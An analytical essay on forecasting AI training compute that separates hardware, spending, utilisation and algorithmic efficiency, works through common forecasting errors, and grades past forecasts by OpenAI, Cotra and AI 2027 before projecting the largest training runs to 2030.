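*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress using the price of running a model with a given benchmark score, which it finds has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about 3 times a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the halving time of 8 months from the 2024 study and a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are similar, but this is weak confirmation because prices for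 running models also reflect better serving software and smaller models, neither of which necessarily makes training cheaper.

Efficiency gains also differ between companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models progress in hardware and methods as available to all developers, but notes that a leading company may keep its methods and data secret. The same 10^25 FLOP can then yield different amounts of effective compute at two companies on the same day, and a trend for the whole field may not describe either company.

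### Closer to capability than a FLOP count

Despite these problems, physical FLOP would be a worse guide to capability, because GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b were trained with about the same amount. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed constant. A forecast based only on FLOP would therefore miss more than half of the progress, unless its assumed relationship between FLOP and capability already accounted for better methods.

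The remaining 0.25 units imply that training compute grew by a factor of e^(0.25 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 4.4 a year. This is close to the factor of 5 that Epoch AI finds directly, so the division between compute and methods is at least plausible. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, the same growth in compute would explain less than 0.2 units, and methods would account for almost two thirds of the progress.

Laws that use a fixed FLOP threshold face the same issue. Suppose training a model takes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. If methods improve threefold in a year, an equally capable model needs only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP the next year and falls below the threshold. A threshold in effective compute would still include it, but regulators would have to choose a reference method and a test, and developers could dispute both. Physical FLOP can be defined without either.

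Laboratories are in a better position to estimate algorithmic efficiency than regulators or outside forecasters. They know their own compute and data, and they can train small models with last year's method and this year's to compare the two scaling curves. These experiments measure algorithmic efficiency only within the range they cover. Laboratories still have to extrapolate to their largest run, though usually over much less than the five orders of magnitude between the LSTM experiments and the models of 2023.

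## Building a forecast from these measures

A forecast of training compute multiplies what a developer will spend by what the money buys:

training compute = hardware spending × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × duration

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

In the hypothetical run from the first section, the chips, servers and network cost $605 million and have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, or 1.65 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, this gives the familiar total:

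605 × 10^6 × 1.65 × 10^10 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

To project the run five years ahead, a forecaster raises the yearly growth factor of each input to the fifth power. Suppose that spending grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, as the cost of leading systems has, performance per dollar by 1.49 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, while utilisation and duration stay the same:

1.9^5 × 1.49^5 × 1 × 1 × 3^5 ≈ 24.8 × 7.3 × 243 ≈ 44,000

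Training compute grows 182-fold to 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and effective compute reaches 1.4 × 10^30, measured against today's methods.

### Where the errors enter

An error in a yearly growth factor compounds over the five years of this calculation, while an error in a starting value is applied only once. If a forecaster overestimates a growth factor by 15%, the result after five years is about twice as high as it should be (1.15^5 ≈ 2.0). Assuming a starting utilisation of 80% when the true figure is 40% would cause an error of the same size.

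Spending figures are easy to misuse because they often cover more than one training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but these sums also pay for experiments and for serving customers. The other measures depend on how they are defined. Performance per dollar varies with the number format and sellers' margins, utilisation with the peak performance used as the denominator, and algorithmic efficiency with the method chosen as the reference.

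The next table compares plausible growth rates for each input. The first row uses 37% a year, which is within the range for a fixed number format, and 49% a year, which Epoch AI found for the average purchase. The second row uses the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| Input | Yearly growth factors | Growth over five years | High value ÷ low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, two estimates | 1.37 and 1.49 | 4.8 and 7.3 | 1.5 |
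| Performance per dollar, 90% interval | 1.36 to 1.66 | 4.7 to 12.6 | 2.7 |
| Cost of the largest run | 2.4 and 3.5 | 80 and 525 | 6.6 |
| Utilisation, from 40% to at most 60% | 1 to 1.08 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duration, from 90 days to at most a year | 1 to 1.32 | 1 to 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, two estimates | 3 and 6 | 243 and 7,776 | 32 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Anson Ho's 80% interval | 2 to 50 | 32 to 310 million | 10 million |

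Algorithmic efficiency dominates the uncertainty, even if the true rate is known to lie between 3 and 6. If the errors are independent, the spreads for performance per dollar, cost and algorithmic efficiency combine like this:

combined spread = e^√((ln 2.7)² + (ln 6.6)² + (ln 32)²) ≈ 60

Perfect knowledge of future chip prices would reduce the combined spread only from about 60 to 50, while perfect knowledge of algorithmic progress would reduce it to about 8. The errors aren't fully independent, since cheaper chips also affect how much developers spend, but the ranking of the inputs would stay the same even if the errors were substantially correlated.

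Spending is the largest uncertainty in a forecast of physical training compute, which leaves out algorithmic efficiency. More precise chip data would help most with questions where the budget is fixed.

### Counting shorter numbers twice

The peak speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 8-fold from the A100 to Blackwell in 16-bit formats, but 32-fold if the A100 runs in 16 bits and Blackwell in FP4. The additional factor of 4 comes from using shorter numbers. If better methods also reduced the FLOP needed for a given performance by a factor of 10 over the same period, and the chips achieved the same share of their peak speed, training would become at most 32 × 10 = 320 times as fast.

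A forecaster who doesn't know about the switch to FP4 might divide this speed-up by the 16-bit hardware gain and attribute the rest to software:

320 ÷ 8 = 40

Multiplying 40 by the 32-fold hardware gain gives 1,280, which is 4 times too high because both figures include the gain from shorter numbers. Over five years, this error inflates the annual growth factor by 32%. Counting that gain only once, as either 8 × 40 or 32 × 10, gives the correct figure of 320.

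A forecaster can make the same mistake with price data. Treating the whole fall in prices in *The Price of Progress* as software progress, then multiplying it by a hardware trend of 49% a year, would overstate five years of progress by a factor of 7.3.

### Extending a utilisation gain past 100%

In the H100 benchmark described earlier, better software raised model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in BF16 from 34% to 54% during 2024, a factor of 1.59. At that rate, MFU would reach 86% after another year and 136% after two. A five-year forecast would include a tenfold gain, but MFU cannot exceed 100%, so the largest possible gain is a factor of 100 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.85.

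Slow trends reach the same ceiling later. If utilisation starts at 40% and grows by a factor of 1.1 a year, it reaches 64% after five years and would pass 100% in the tenth.

A better method is to extrapolate the share of peak performance that is lost, because the resulting MFU forecast can't exceed 100%. That share fell from 66% to 46% in 2024, a drop of 30%. If it kept falling by 30% a year, MFU would be about 92% after five more years. This is still very optimistic, given how much communication large clusters need.

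Training time also has a practical limit, and Epoch AI warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but a forecast would then need to include faster growth in spending.

### The world's chips are not one cluster

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI used about 1.7 million.

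The table shows how much each quantity of hardware could compute in 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak. The row for OpenAI's training assumes that the company used 40% of its chips for training, a share that also appears in the AI 2027 forecast below. The last row is calculated backwards from xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026.

| Hardware at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
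|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 6 × 10^28 |
| All chips in operation | 16 million | 5 × 10^28 |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.7 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI's chips used for training | 0.7 million | 2 × 10^27 |
| Enough for the largest known run | 0.16 million | 5 × 10^26 |

Treating the world's operating chips as one cluster overestimates the largest known run by a factor of 100. The number format can double that overestimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s, so multiplying by that figure gives twice as many operations as the table shows.

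Growth rates also differ. Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of about 4 in 2025, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The largest runs can grow faster than world capacity only while leading developers take a larger share of that capacity, lengthen their runs or devote more of their chips to a single model.

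Epoch AI's article gives an example of the first possibility. If two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for the world's stock of compute, the leading developer's share and the fraction of that share used for one training run.

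### OpenAI's "AI and compute" (2018)

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the operations used to train individual models. It argued that this number was more relevant than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. It counted operations directly when papers gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated them by multiplying GPU time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. Compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising about 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

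OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years and called it a mistake to be confident that growth would stop soon, though it noted that cost would eventually limit it. It did not forecast a particular value. In July 2018, Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would quickly become unaffordable.

Carey was right. By OpenAI's count, AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months from late 2017 would have brought training compute to about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less. Growth stalled almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten on OpenAI's trend.

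A forecaster could have seen the problem by separating price from spending. If compute grows tenfold a year and performance per dollar grows 40%, spending must grow about sevenfold a year (10 ÷ 1.4). OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs in 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million that year, the hardware for one run would have cost $1 trillion by 2024, which was OpenAI's estimate of the world's annual hardware budget.

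The trend had been so steep partly because researchers started with so few chips. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, and most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight. Moving to hundreds of chips made compute grow rapidly at a cost that was small for companies, but that growth could not be repeated at the same speed.

### Cotra's biological anchors (2020)

Ajeya Cotra's report used separate assumptions for prices and budgets. It assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so performance per dollar would grow by 32% a year. By 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, and the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars.

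The assumed rate fits the 30–40% a year found for a fixed number format, but is well below the 49% found for the average purchase. The assumed level is close to that of the hypothetical run, which gets about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar with rented chips and 6 × 10^17 with owned ones. Cotra's estimate would seem too pessimistic by a factor of 5 if we ignored utilisation and the cost of the rest of the cluster, because a $30,000 H100 running at its full 16-bit peak for two years would perform 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

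Together, Cotra's two assumptions imply a largest run of:

4 × 10^17 × 10^9 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is very close to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since that estimate is uncertain.

Cotra's date for human-level AI has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces this mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's later estimate was 200%, or a factor of 3. Combined with somewhat faster growth in physical compute, this raised the growth of effective compute from a factor of 3.6 a year to 10.7. After five years, the totals differ by a factor of about 230, and algorithmic progress alone accounts for 65 of it:

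(3.0 ÷ 1.3)^5 ≈ 65

For algorithmic progress, Cotra had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a factor of 1.7 a year, and lowered that figure because progress on a broad task might be slower. The report described algorithmic progress as the part Cotra had researched least. Astral Codex Ten also describes a recalculation of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, in which using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the median date from 2043 to 2030.

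The size of Cotra's error is uncertain because the factor of 3 is inferred. If the true rate were the 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues found, the error from algorithmic progress over five years would be a factor of 11 instead of 65. Prices and training compute are a firmer test, and Cotra did well on both.

### The compute forecast of AI 2027 (2025)

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), measures hardware in H100-equivalents based on total processing performance (TPP). It assumes that the chip area produced each year grows by a factor of 1.65 and performance per unit of area by a factor of 1.35, so the world's stock of H100-equivalents grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

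Dean's forecast of a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million in operation and 20 million sold. The forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. If sales grew by a factor of 2.5 in 2026, as the trend since 2024 suggests, the total would exceed 50 million.

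Dean's forecast for the leading company was also close, at an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million during the year.

The chip forecast was too high or too low depending on the number format. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but NVIDIA rates it at 4,000. Dean's figure corresponds to a TPP of 96,000, but the actual chip has 140,000 because its 8-bit and 4-bit modes are unusually fast.

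The largest training run fits worst. Dean projected 4 × 10^27 FLOP for a run ending in February 2026. The forecast multiplied the world's 18 million H100-equivalents by the leading company's 9% share and the 40% of its compute spent on training:

18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

At 30% utilisation for eight months, these yield 4 × 10^27 FLOP. But the largest known run as of July 2026 was still Grok 4, which used an eighth of that. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the scenario's compute predictions were mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest run. It estimated that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Epoch AI also has little data on closed models since early 2025,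 so a larger run may have gone unrecorded.

Dean's calculation allocates the company's whole training budget to one model. By Dean's account, OpenAI had a training budget of about 10^27 FLOP in 2024, but its largest pre-training run used only about 3 × 10^26. Applying the same proportion would have lowered the 2026 forecast to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have used a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a large run. It also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models, which may have discouraged others from attempting a run of that size.

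The table summarises the forecasts of physical compute.

| Forecast | Measure | Assumption | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute of the largest run | Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, if extrapolated | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra, 2020 | FLOP per dollar and cost of the largest run | Price halves every 2.5 years, cost reaches $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
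| Dean, 2025 | World stock of chips | Growth by a factor of 2.25 a year | 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| Dean, 2025 | Compute of the largest run | One model receives the leader's whole training budget | 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 | 5 × 10^26 known by July 2026 |

### Projections for 2030

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines what this would require in investment, data, hardware and energy. Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, five more years of such growth would give:

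5 × 10^26 × 5^5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP

Across the interval for the growth rate, the forecast ranges from 5 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^30 FLOP. On this trend, a training run would already have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, five times the largest one known at that time.

A projection based on clusters gives a much lower number. If the leading system's peak performance keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, starting from Colossus, it will reach about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s by June 2030. A 90-day run on the whole system at 40% utilisation would then use 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about a twentieth of the first projection. Extending the run to half a year would double that.

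Costs also make the lower projection more plausible. Grok 4 cost on the order of $1 billion, based on the FLOP-per-dollar figures for the hypothetical run. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $500 billion.

In its article on compute shares, Epoch AI doubts that leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute once they hold most of the world's supply. To sustain that pace, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year. Even doubling it annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

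The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, another scenario project, predicts that growth in global AI compute will slow from a factor of about 2.2 a year today to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. If the yearly factor fell in equal steps, total compute would rise 14-fold in five years, compared with 52-fold if it stayed at 2.2.

10^29 FLOP therefore seems a better central estimate than 10^30 for the largest training run in 2030. Even 10^29 FLOP is above the roughly 10^28 FLOP at which H100 clusters with small batches start to lose efficiency.

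Forecasts for a lower threshold depend less on what one developer decides. According to Epoch AI, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. However, regulators can only count models whose compute they can estimate.

### One trend line or several models

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) recommends multiplying rated speed by utilisation, tracking memory bandwidth more closely and using MLPerf training times to measure progress on real workloads. It describes a "processing overhang", in which chips can do arithmetic faster than their memory and connections can supply the data.

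Correcting for utilisation often changes a forecast's level much more than its growth rate. Assuming 40% utilisation in every year lowers the whole forecast by 60% but leaves its growth rate unchanged. The growth rate changes only if utilisation changes, as when MFU fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100 in tests of the same models.

Bandwidth has become more important since 2021 because developers now generate a lot of text during training. For ordinary pre-training, however, multiplying a forecast by bandwidth growth would usually be wrong, since large batches keep the arithmetic units busy.

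Heim's third suggestion works well for comparing chips, because measured training times can be compared without choosing a number format. But MLPerf results can't show how many chips developers will buy.

A more radical proposal would replace the single trend line with a separate model for each chip architecture. Each model would track bottlenecks in the chip's design, manufacture and use in data centres, and its forecast would change when engineers removed a bottleneck. Supporters argue that chips without external memory are hard to compare with others, and that a design needing much less power could overturn forecasts based on NVIDIA's chips.

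This could matter a lot for running models. Suppose buyers spend 5% of their money on a new kind of chip that does ten times as much useful work per dollar. Total capacity then rises by 45%:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

That gain equals about a year of normal progress in performance per dollar, and a 20% share would multiply capacity by 2.8. A trend line fitted to GPUs would not include either gain.

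So far, though, NVIDIA supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest with chips that work in broadly similar ways. Even the proposal's supporters expect GPUs to dominate until 2028. They haven't yet published a full method, so nobody can check its track record. Each additional model would need its own estimates of costs, production and performance, and for new architectures these would mostly be guesses. It seems more practical to keep one main forecast and add a separate model for an architecture once it has a noticeable share of sales.

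The record of simple trend forecasts is a reasonable argument for using them. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress, and that correcting one growth rate would have brought her forecast close to current expectations. OpenAI's trend is the obvious counterexample. Both extrapolated past growth, but Cotra multiplied a price trend by an explicit budget, while OpenAI's line combined the two and hid how fast spending had to rise. Dean's forecast was also most accurate where it followed production and least accurate where it assumed how a company would divide its compute.

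Forecasting a few separate trends, each with a ceiling where one exists, therefore seems better than fitting a single trend line or modeling every chip in detail. The table matches common forecasting questions to measures and the corrections those measures need.

| Question | Measure | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the largest training run be? | Leading developer's chips × share used for one run × useful FLOP/s per chip × duration | Leave out experiments and customer use; cap utilisation and duration |
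| How much AI computing power will the world have? | Stock in H100-equivalents | Subtract chips not yet installed and retired chips; keep one number format |
| How much compute will a fixed budget buy? | Useful FLOP per dollar | Include servers and network; use one definition of cost; check whether margins changed |
| How large a cluster can a site support? | Available power × FLOP/s per watt | Include cooling and other overhead; use the chips that the site will actually have |
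| How much faster will new chips train a model? | MLPerf time to train | Compare the same model, round and number of chips |
| How much will more chips shorten a run? | Scaling efficiency and critical batch size | Use a cluster of similar size; include additional tokens needed by larger batches |
| How quickly will models generate answers during training? | Memory bandwidth, memory size and measured throughput | Match the length of the answers and the number generated at once |
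| How many models will exceed a legal threshold? | Training compute of each model | Follow the law's definition of training; allow for unpublished figures |
| How capable will future models be? | Effective compute | Keep one reference method; remove hardware and format gains from the software trend; use a wide range for algorithmic progress |
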